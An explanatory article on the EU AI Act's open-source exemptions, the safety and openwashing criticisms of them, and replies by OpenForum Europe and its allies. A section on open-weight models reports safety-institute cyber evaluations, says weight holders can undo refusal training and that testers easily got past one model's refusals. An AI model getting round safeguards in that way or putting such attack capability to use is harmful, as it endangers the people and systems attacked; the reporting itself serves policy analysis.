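# Criticism of the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions and OpenForum Europe's replies

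## What the AI Act exempts and what OpenForum Europe asked for

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024 and taking effect in stages. It imposes more duties on AI products that pose more risk, and exempts developers who release their work under free and open-source licences from some of these duties. Critics of this open-source exemption say that it allows capable models to be released with too little oversight and mostly helps large technology companies, some of which call their models "open" with little justification. OpenForum Europe and its allies have defended the exemption, chiefly because they think open development helps European innovation and lets outsiders inspect AI.

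OpenForum Europe (OFE) is a not-for-profit think tank in Brussels that advises European policymakers on open source software and open standards, which are technical specifications that anyone may implement. Graham Taylor, Basil Cousins and Robert Blatchford founded it in 2002. It has produced little on the AI Act. The main item is a letter it signed with seven other organisations in April 2023, while the European Parliament was still working on its version of the law.

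### Open source, weights and models

Software is open source when its licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share it. With an ordinary program, access to the source code is usually enough to exercise those rights. An AI model is harder to open because its behaviour also depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions) set during training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and train it further, but the weights alone don't show which texts or images the developer trained it on.

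The Act treats models and systems separately. A system is the finished thing that people use, such as a chatbot, and includes a model and the software around it. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and fit into many products; drafts of the law from 2023 also used the term "foundation model". Whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the EU market is its provider, whether or not they charge for it. A volunteer group that gives a model away can be a provider, and so can a company outside Europe.

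### The exemption as enacted

The exemption is spread over several articles, which Osborne (2025) sets out in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, written for Linux Foundation Europe. Article 2(12) has the broadest wording. It exempts open-source systems from the Act, with three exceptions. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, are still covered. So are systems that fall under Article 5, which bans practices such as social scoring, and those under Article 50, which requires chatbot providers to tell people they are talking to a machine and providers of image and text generators to mark the output as artificial.

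After those exceptions, Osborne says, the exemption covers only minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, on which the Act places no obligations anyway. That may be slightly too strong, since Article 4 obliges all providers to support their staff's understanding of AI, and on a plain reading Article 2(12) exempts open-source providers from that as well. Either way, the exemption is far narrower than its wording suggests, and open-source chatbots and hiring tools are still subject to the Act.

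Article 25(4) requires a company that builds a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on what information, access and help the suppliers will give. Those who publish tools, services, processes or components under an open-source licence are exempt. For example, the maintainer of an open-source data-processing library does not need such an agreement with a manufacturer that puts the library in a medical device. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

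For general-purpose models, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) provide substantive relief. To qualify, the developer must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. Which licences meet this test is disputed. The exemption affects each duty as follows.

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
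|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of training, testing and evaluation, Art. 53(1)(a) | Lifted | Applies |
| Information for firms that build the model into their systems, Art. 53(1)(b) | Lifted | Applies |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law, Art. 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of the training content, Art. 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies |
| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere, Art. 54 | Lifted | Applies |
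| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity, Art. 55 | Does not arise | Applies |

The table has a right-hand column because the exemption does not cover the most capable models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or FLOP. According to Osborne, the research group Epoch AI counted 25 models above that threshold in February 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and the French company Mistral's Large 2. Their providers must meet every duty in the table, whatever the licence. The Commission can change the threshold as technology changes, and critics doubt that counting operations identifies the right models.

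Recital 103 also says that AI components that are sold "or otherwise monetised" should not benefit from the exemptions, though uploading a component to an open repository does not by itself count as monetising it. Recitals are part of a law's preamble. They guide how the articles are read but are not rules themselves, and Article 2(12) does not contain this limit. OpenForum Europe's short explainer, *Understanding the AI Act & Open Source* (2025), presents the recital straight after Article 2(12) as a qualification of it, but does not discuss how far it narrows the article.

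Most of OFE's explainer concerns how providers can carry out the duties that remain. The Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document, describes how providers of general-purpose models can comply. OFE objected that the Code's first two drafts contained two requirements that free software projects could never meet, because they would have had to restrict how people use the software, which an open-source licence cannot do. The third draft, from March 2025, fixed both problems. It exempted models under open-source licences from one copyright measure and let providers answer "none exists" when asked about their acceptable use policy. Osborne credits the second change to input from open-source advocates but does not name OFE.

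### The letter of April 2023

OFE first intervened before any of this was settled. Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023) records that OFE and seven other organisations wrote on 14 April 2023 to the members of the European Parliament in charge of the bill, ahead of a vote planned for 26 April. The other seven were GitHub and Hugging Face, companies that host code and AI models; EleutherAI and LAION, non-profit groups that build models and datasets; Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia; Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing creative work; and Open Future, another think tank.

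The signatories asked Parliament to strike one sentence from the draft of 23 March, which they reproduced in a footnote. The draft exempted open-source components from the law unless a provider put them on the market or into service as part of a high-risk system, a banned system or one with transparency duties. The sentence they opposed removed much of that exemption: "This exemption should not apply to fundamental general purpose Al models". Such models would have had to meet a separate list of duties in a new Article 28b, whether or not they were open source.

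The full text, Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, calls much of the draft's scope "well-reasoned" and accepts that all commercially deployed systems and all high-risk systems, including open-source ones, should face the relevant requirements. It agrees that the risks of general-purpose AI call for careful scrutiny, but seeks to protect research and development by people who publish models and do not sell them.

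Their case was mainly economic. They wrote that open source software contributes between €65 billion and €95 billion to the EU's GDP, and that open tools have driven AI innovation for years. The GDP figure comes from a 2021 study that OFE itself carried out for the Commission with Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, and the draft law already cited it. The figure covers software in general, so it supports the value of open AI models only by analogy. Their other economic argument was more directly about AI. They said open projects had upset the assumption that only large companies in two countries would develop AI, and so gave Europe a path of its own. They also argued that open models are more transparent, because academics and regulators can study their biases and security flaws without depending on the companies that made them.

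The signatories used EleutherAI to illustrate the burden of the disputed sentence. The group released its models so that scientists and auditors could study them, and did not run them as a service. Under Article 28b, it would still have had to spend time on conformity assessment and enter its models in an EU database. The signatories wrote that in one recent project EleutherAI had released 154 models for each of 16 architectures, which would have meant 2,464 registrations ("nearly 2500" in the letter).

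The project was a set of language models called Pythia, and the 2,464 registrations would have covered only 16 models. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight architectures, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers trained each one twice, once on a public collection of text called the Pile and once on a copy of it without near-duplicates. They saved 154 checkpoints, or copies of the weights, for each model over 143,000 training steps: 144 at even intervals, starting before the first step, and ten more within the first 512 steps. Sixteen of the registrations would therefore have been for untrained models.

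It is unclear from the clauses the signatories reproduced whether each checkpoint would have needed its own entry. If only finished models counted, the total would have been 16, so 2,464 is best treated as a worst case. The complaint holds with either number, since even 16 conformity procedures are a burden for a small non-profit that sells nothing.

The checkpoints do support the argument from transparency. In one experiment, Biderman and colleagues resumed training the models from a late checkpoint after changing most of the pronouns in the remaining text to feminine ones. Making this change for the last 7% or 21% of the run lowered the models' gender bias on a targeted benchmark. An outsider could repeat the experiment only because EleutherAI had published the training data and code as well as the weights. The result is therefore good evidence for releases as complete as Pythia, but much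 weaker evidence for releasing weights alone.

### What the signatories gained and failed to gain

Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the sentence that shut foundation models out of the exemption. In July, six of the eight signatories tried again with a longer paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. OFE and Wikimedia did not sign it, so its proposals came from OFE's allies, not from OFE.

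The six picked out the requirements in Article 28b that a volunteer project could not meet. Such a project could not run a quality management system, which needs dedicated staff and a final product to aim at, or log the energy use of computers that belonged to somebody else. It was also unclear who would keep the documents for ten years when a project might have no legal existence (EleutherAI had been an informal group for nearly three years). The six proposed two tiers instead. Every foundation model on the market would have to meet baseline duties on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or above a threshold set by the AI Office, the Commission's new enforcement body.

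The Act as passed resembles the July paper more than the April letter. It has two tiers and a threshold, though this does not prove that the paper influenced legislators. Open-source general-purpose models did get their own exemption, the core of what OFE and the others had wanted in April. Article 53 contains no duty to register models or run a quality management system, so the 2,464 registrations never happened. The law is even more lenient on documentation than the July paper, whose signatories had been willing to accept technical documentation as a baseline for everyone and had called it necessary to any successful open source project. Legislators lifted that duty for open-source models but kept the duties on copyright and training content.

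The April letter failed to secure an exemption from those two duties. Without the disputed sentence, a developer who published a general-purpose model and did nothing commercial with it would have had no obligations under the draft. Under the Act, the same developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, the exemption does not apply at all, even to a non-profit. EleutherAI was well below that threshold at the time. Its largest Pythia model took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of the threshold, based on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (fragment of text) in training.

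A less visible loss is the March 2023 draft's provision that posting a component on an open repository did not count as placing it on the market, which would have kept the person who posted it outside the law. The signatories called that clarity "essential" for open collaboration. Recital 103 as enacted states only that posting does not count as monetisation. A provider can place a model on the market free of charge, so uploading one can still trigger the remaining duties.

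### The 2026 amendments and the duties now in force

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment left the open-source exemption almost unchanged. Articles 2(12), 53 and 54 are the same, as is Article 51, which contains the threshold. Legislators reworded Article 25(4) but kept its sentence on open source, and they added fines for suppliers and manufacturers who breach the rest of the paragraph. These fines will make the relief for open-source components more valuable once Article 25 applies. That article belongs to the rules on high-risk systems, which the Omnibus postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

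The duties on general-purpose models were not delayed. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the Omnibus neither suspends nor defers them. The AI Office has enforced the rules on documentation, copyright and training summaries since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For an open-source provider below the threshold, the enforcement risk comes from the copyright policy and training summary requirements.

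Open-source systems have also come under more rules during 2026, because the exemption in Article 2(12) never covered these rules. The transparency duties of Article 50 took effect on 2 August, and providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. A new ban also began on 2 December on systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. It covers systems made for that purpose and those that foreseeably produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and lack reasonable safeguards.

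Open-source developers are not exempt from the ban, but recital 12 of the Omnibus makes some allowance for them. When users get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, for example as an open-source release. A company that runs an image generator on its own website can watch for misuse and block it, but a developer who has published the weights has no such control over the copies. The Omnibus does not define how much retraining by a user counts as a "significant" modification.

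## The safety objection to exempting capable models, and the reply

The safety objection begins with the control developers lose when they publish a model's weights. They can no longer ban abusive users, repair a weakness in every copy or withdraw the model, because other people hold copies on machines the developers can't see. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this loss of control as irreversible, but says hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which puts off many casual users, though people who already downloaded it keep their copies.

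Such copies don't need a data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models of a year earlier or less. Developers do train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can often undo that training, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

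Critics also worry about companies that build products on open models. These companies inherit a model's flaws, and its developer can publish a fix but can't make anyone install it. They may also lack the means to assess the model's risks. In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament complained to the Commission that some very large companies call their models open source but withhold code and information about training data. They argued that small firms building on such models would struggle to assess risks related to data protection, bias and copyright. Their letter, which the Open Source Initiative hosts as *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), asked the Commission to rule that these models do not qualify for the exemption, but did not ask it to end the exemption.

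### Who pressed the objection in 2023

Parliament and the member states negotiated the final law in the second half of 2023, and both started from drafts that covered general-purpose models whatever their licence. In *RCG Position Paper*, Bas (2023) urged them to keep that rule for the most capable "frontier" models. Guillem Bas wrote the paper for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation that works to reduce extreme risks from AI. He argued that a provider who can't intervene after release must be more confident beforehand that the model won't cause unacceptable harm, so evaluation and risk assessment matter more for an open frontier model than for a closed one. He would have exempted other open models because of their value for outside oversight and safety research.

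Bas also wanted frontier providers to keep control of their models "along the entire value chain". Taken literally, this demand would have banned open frontier models, because providers cannot keep control of a model once they publish its weights. But the legal text he proposed required continuing control only when a provider offered the model as a service.

ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, opposed Parliament's proposed "blanket exemption" for open-source components, even though it already left out foundation models. In *AIA Trilogue Topics*, Muller and Rebrean pointed out that nobody had defined an open-source AI component, so companies could claim the status illegitimately. They also warned that a well-meaning company could use an exempt but unrepresentative dataset in a high-risk system and end up discriminating against people. That company would also have to bring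 the component up to the Act's standards by itself, which might be impossible, so the exemption might not even help open source commercially.

Muller and Rebrean were willing to consider a narrower exemption. They asked for a strict definition, a review of each duty to see whether open-source developers could meet it, and a way to intervene if a component became too risky. For general-purpose models, legislators did broadly decide duty by duty what to exempt.

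Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023) supports both open source and duties on developers. Mozilla told the negotiators that only a model's original developer can deal with some risks. It asked for proportionate duties on open-source developers and said it was not seeking an exemption for its own commercial work.

### The case for openness

Defenders of the exemption largely accept that release is irreversible. *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022), from the American think tank Brookings, criticised an earlier draft that would have exempted developers who banned misuse and prevented it. Open-source developers could never meet that condition because they can't monitor how people use a published model. Brookings took this as a reason to regulate risky applications and leave open models alone. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative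 AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) also counts the inability to recall a model as a net negative, but concludes that the benefits of openness outweigh the risks and that the law should target improper use.

OFE and its co-signatories took a similar position in April 2023, when they accepted rules for commercial deployment and high-risk systems. Such rules work well for an employer that screens applicants with an open model, because a regulator can find the employer and inspect the tool. They do much less to stop criminals, who are already breaking the law and won't file documentation.

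The other main argument is that openness aids scrutiny. LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* said that publishing data, models and methods lets researchers and authorities audit a model, study how it works and prepare countermeasures. LAION added that without open models, European researchers would depend on a few foreign firms and have no say in how the technology develops. The research argument has good support. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating models, comparing them or studying their inner workings, partly because their developers disclose too little for outsiders to rule out other explanations of a result. AISI itself relies on access to weights for some of its safety research.

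Scrutiny works better against bias than against misuse. If a researcher finds that a model marks down women's job applications, companies that use it can correct the fault or switch models, and most have reason to. If the researcher finds that the model can help with a cyberattack, the developer can make the next version safer, but an attacker will keep using the old one.

Researchers can also sometimes test a model without a public release. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 before its planned open-weight release in July 2026. They could run only some of their tests because of how the developer hosted the model (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Arrangements like this reduce the risk from publication but leave outsiders dependent on the developer, which is what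 advocates of openness want to avoid.

A more direct reply to the misuse argument is that open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence built against one attack can then block a vast number of others. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because hospitals can't change tactics within a week the way ransomware gangs can.

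OFE does not appear to have replied to the argument about catastrophic misuse. The April 2023 letter agreed that general-purpose AI needs careful scrutiny but did not discuss what happens if a dangerous model can't be recalled. OFE's April 2025 explainer doesn't mention the problem. The replies above come from OFE's allies and from others who favour open models.

### How far open models trail, and how well their safeguards hold

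If open-weight models are well behind closed ones, defenders have time to prepare for a dangerous capability before anyone can download it. Epoch AI measured the gap in general capability from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to outscore that earlier leader.

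Epoch thinks this may understate the gap, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs don't always release their best work. *How far behind are open models?* supports the first reason. Using about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks, it found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, where developers can't tune a model to the questions.

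AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed models in hacking skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older on this test, at an estimated $46 per run against about $85. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

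Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the newest closed models. On the same simulated network, UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

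An open-weight model can lag behind the leading models and still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in hacking skills, with GLM-5.3 the best of them. Later that month, it reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, which Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

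The safeguards on these models were weak even before anyone tampered with them. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused some of UK AISI's short tasks, but the testers overcame this with little effort. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. These tests don't show how much better closed models are protected, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities.

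None of these lags measures the time that withholding a model would gain. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes between the gap between release dates, the time a particular attacker needs to find a substitute, and the time it takes to put an attack or a defence into practice. A government's hackers might have good alternatives to an open model, while an amateur might have none, so estimating the benefit of a restriction requires knowing which of them it delays.

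### Does the compute threshold find the dangerous models?

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP was the legislators' compromise between the two sides. The Act generally doesn't require providers of models below it, open or closed, to evaluate the models or mitigate their risks. Ending the open-source exemption would therefore do little about misuse of smaller models. Regulators would get technical documentation and an EU representative to contact, but providers would still have no duty to build safeguards. Critics who fear misuse have more reason to object to the threshold than to the exemption.

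They have good evidence that training compute is an unreliable guide to capability. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for six models, along with the models' scores on its index.

| Model and release date | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
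| GPT-5, August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 used little more than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute and scored 22 points higher, a gap far outside the margin of error. Yet the Act presumes that GPT-4, but not Kimi K2.5, poses systemic risk. It is unclear whether GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 exceed the Act's compute threshold, because Epoch gives no compute figures for GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, earlier models from the same companies.

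There is also some evidence on biological risk, which matters because a high general score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's pre-release tests of gpt-oss-120b. On questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting in biological work, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The top models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Answering such questions is easier than doing the laboratory work, but gpt-oss-120b was trained with about half the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

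In 2023, Bas favoured compute as a starting point because it is easy to measure and correlates with performance. He warned, however, that better algorithms would achieve the same capabilities with less compute, and that some narrow systems, such as models for drug discovery, carry serious risks even though they use little compute. He suggested an initial threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which only seven models then exceeded, and adding other benchmarks.

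All three open models in the table would have been above his threshold. So would Mixtral 8x22B, a 2024 open-weight model from Mistral that scores 121 on Epoch's index, below GPT-4. A lower threshold therefore covers more of the capable models but also regulates weak ones. His threshold still would not have covered EleutherAI, the small non-profit in the April 2023 letter, because its largest Pythia model used about one-fiftieth of 10^24 FLOP.

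The threshold only creates a presumption, and under Article 51 the Commission can also designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It may consider benchmark results in doing so. This comes close to the power to intervene that Muller and Rebrean wanted. The power works better for closed models, because their providers can still add safeguards if the Commission decides after release. With an open model, the Commission would have to act before publication to affect the copies people download.

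The exemption matters more to companies that build on open models. Providers of closed models must give these companies information about a model's capabilities and limits, but providers of exempt models need not. A firm that builds a hiring tool on an exempt model must still meet the high-risk rules, possibly with less information.

### The dispute over the Code of Practice

OFE's objection to the early drafts of the Code of Practice also rested on developers' lack of control over published copies. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 19*, the first draft set out what a provider's acceptable use policy should contain, including prohibited uses and rules for cutting off people who misused the model. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, under the second draft, providers were to prohibit copyright-infringing uses in these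 policies.

OpenForum Europe objected that free software projects could not apply these use restrictions. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source, explained why in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*. The sixth rule of that definition forbids a licence to discriminate against any field of activity, even a harmful one. A developer would have had to choose between following the Code and remaining open source.

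Some developers do want such limits. Muller and Rebrean cited the Hippocratic License, which was written for open-source communities and allows people to use software only if they respect human rights. It isn't an open-source licence under OSI's rule.

OFE's explainer does not mention that the two requirements affected different sets of projects. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) excluded open-source models without systemic risk from its transparency section, so that section's requirement for a use policy mattered only to the largest open models. The copyright measure was a problem for more projects.

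The Code is voluntary, but it mattered to OFE because OFE expected it to be the main guide until the EU's harmonised standards are ready. Companies that follow those standards will be legally presumed to comply with the Act, whereas following the Code gives no such presumption. OSI expected the standards to draw on the Code.

OSI raised the conflict after the first draft, saw no improvement in the second, and then wrote to the Code's chairs with "like-minded organizations". OSI doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether OFE was involved. The third draft, of 11 March 2025, removed both obstacles. A member of OSI's staff later explained in an online discussion that the draft had made use policies optional for closed models too, though OSI would have accepted an exemption for open source alone. So the change also lifted the requirement for companies that can enforce a use policy by closing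 a customer's account.

The final Code of July 2025 narrowed the third draft's copyright exemption for open-source models. Under Measure 1.4 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), most providers must prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Open-source providers must instead "alert users to the prohibition of copyright infringing uses of the model" in its documentation, "without prejudice to the free and open source nature of the license". COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, welcomed this in *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) as preserving the earlier improvement. A notice leaves the licence intact because it reminds users of existing law without adding a restriction.

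The same measure requires technical safeguards against reproducing protected training material, with no exception for open source. If OFE quoted the sentence from the third draft in full, that draft exempted open models from this requirement as well, and the final text is somewhat stricter than the one OFE praised in April 2025.

Removing the use restrictions probably did little to reduce safety. OSI argued that they were unenforceable, since a user could delete the restriction or ignore the policy. That is largely true of people who mean harm, though a licence term might have given a developer grounds to sue an identifiable company. OSI's argument also depends on developers being unable to control published models, which is what worries the critics. The Code deals with severe risks in a separate chapter on safety and security, which applies to both open and closed models, but only if they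 carry systemic risk.

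## Openwashing, Llama and the dispute over what counts as open source

The exemption covers models released under "free and open-source" licences, but the Act doesn't list the licences that qualify. A company whose licence grants most but not all of the required rights can benefit from calling its model open source, with little risk until a regulator objects. Critics use the term "openwashing" for applying the label while withholding rights or information that open source requires.

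In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) treat openwashing as "avoision", meaning conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. The EU exempts open models from some duties because it expects such models to help research and the European economy. A firm that publishes something of little use to others gets the exemption without providing those benefits. It might withhold documentation, put the model behind a sign-up form, or release one that costs too much for most people to run. These were mostly predictions, since there was little evidence yet of how firms were responding to the Act.

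The usual example of openwashing is Llama, Meta's family of language models. Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta’s Llama claims to be open source*, found it credible that Meta used the label partly because of the exemption. He also cited Steve O'Grady's counterargument that Meta was already misusing the term in 2017, when it put a custom licence on its web software React. The timing also makes this explanation less likely, because Meta called Llama 2 open source in July 2023, a month after Parliament had voted to keep foundation models out of the exemption. The Act may have given Meta a reason to keep the label, but it probably wasn't why Meta chose it.

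### The 2024 study

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), two language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, first set out the charge of openwashing in full in *Rethinking open source generative AI*. They examined 40 text generators and six image generators whose makers described them as open. They judged each on 14 dimensions, including training data, source code, weights, scientific papers and licences. A system earned one point for each open dimension, half a point for each partly open one and nothing for each closed one.

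A few text generators came close to full openness, including OLMo Instruct, from the research institute AllenAI, and BloomZ, from the research collaboration BigScience. For roughly the bottom third, developers shared the weights and little else. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all had models in the lower ranks.

Comparing BloomZ with Llama 2 shows what the scores measure. BloomZ's developers published the training code and documented the data in detail. Meta published only scripts for running Llama 2 and described the data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". It didn't disclose the million or more human judgements it had used to fine-tune the model, and it required people to fill in a form to get the weights. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concluded that Llama was "at best" open-weight and closed in almost every other respect, and they found Llama 3 no better.

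They gave two warnings about the AI Act, based on a February 2024 draft. One was that the exemption would let companies avoid disclosing their training data and methods in detail. This is true, but it affects the public less than it might seem, because the technical documentation that open-source providers can skip would otherwise go to regulators on request, and the other exempted information would go to firms that build on the model. Providers must still publish a summary of training content.

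They also warned that if the licence alone decides what counts as open source, a company can put an approved licence on the weights, the part of a model that is hardest to understand, and keep the rest secret. They compared this to fair trade coffee, which large companies used for marketing while weakening its standards. This objection applies to the Act as passed, because a provider doesn't have to disclose its training data to qualify for the exemption.

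### The parliamentarians' letter and the Commission's answer

The 31 members of the European Parliament who complained to the Commission in April 2025 objected to licences as well as secrecy. Eighteen were Social Democrats, and the others included Greens, liberals and two members of the centre-right European People's Party. In the letter on the Open Source Initiative's website, they wrote that Parliament had meant to exempt systems that anyone could use "without restrictions on user or use case". They said Llama was "only free and open until a business wants to compete with them", and accused Meta of banning its use to train other AI systems and of requiring anyone who built a highly successful product on it to negotiate a special licence.

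The first accusation was out of date. Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbade using the model or its output to improve any other large language model, but the *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* of July 2024 does not contain that clause. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* allows people to distribute other AI models that contain Llama, provided they display "Built with Llama".

The second accusation was partly right. Since Llama 2, Meta has required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence, a condition that Fortune (2023) described as a way to lock out rivals. But the Llama 3.1 licence counts users in the month before that version came out, so a start-up that later passed that threshold could keep using Llama 3.1 without Meta's permission, though it might need permission to move to a newer version.

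The Commission responded to the general problem three months later, in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A licence doesn't qualify if it lacks any of the rights to access, use, modify or redistribute the model. The European Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to research or non-commercial use
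- bans on redistribution
- restrictions that begin above a certain number of users
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses

Developers can still require credit or require that modified versions carry the same terms. They can also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the limits are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users.

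The guidelines also exclude models that the provider monetises. Monetisation includes selling access, charging for commercial use while academic use is free, and hosting the model only on a website that shows advertisements. Optional paid support does not disqualify a model.

The Commission agreed with the parliamentarians about licences but not about training data. It said open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data because an open-source release may reveal little about that data, but it did not make fuller disclosure a condition of the exemption.

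### How Llama measures up

Llama fails the licence test because of its 700-million-user clause. The guidelines rule out any restriction based on the number of users, even one like this that affects very few companies.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) withholds the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies based there. Scout and Maverick, the two Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025, are both multimodal. European companies therefore have no right to build products with them, although Europeans may use products that others have built. It is hard to justify applying an exemption meant to encourage innovation in Europe to a model released on these terms.

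The policy's other restrictions are less clear-cut. The Commission would probably accept the ban on uses such as weapons development as a safety measure. But the policy also bans uses related to operating critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery where there is a risk of injury, and it is uncertain whether such a broad ban would count as proportionate.

Meta's secrecy about training data doesn't disqualify Llama from the Act's open-source exemptions. According to the OSAI Index, a public database that grades the openness of AI models, Meta has described Llama 4's training data only in general terms, much as it did for Llama 2.

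Llama's licence is free of royalties, but if Meta charged a company above the user limit, the arrangement would match the Commission's example of a model that is free only up to a certain scale. The request form could also count as monetisation, because the Commission treats a demand for personal data as a kind of payment unless the provider uses the data strictly for security.

The largest Llama models also face the compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, that makes:

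6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold, so the exemption would not apply even under a fully open-source licence. The licence matters for smaller versions. Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text would have needed about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

### Meta's defence and its newer models

When Meta launched Llama 2, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that open source speeds up innovation by letting far more people build on new technology, Fortune reported. This is a reasonable argument for publishing the model's weights, and the licence's user limit leaves nearly all developers free to build on them. But it doesn't justify calling the licence open source when it excludes some users.

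Meta still publishes the weights of some of its models. It kept the first version of its new model, Muse Spark, closed in April 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta then returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. In October, it released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, notes that Meta is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

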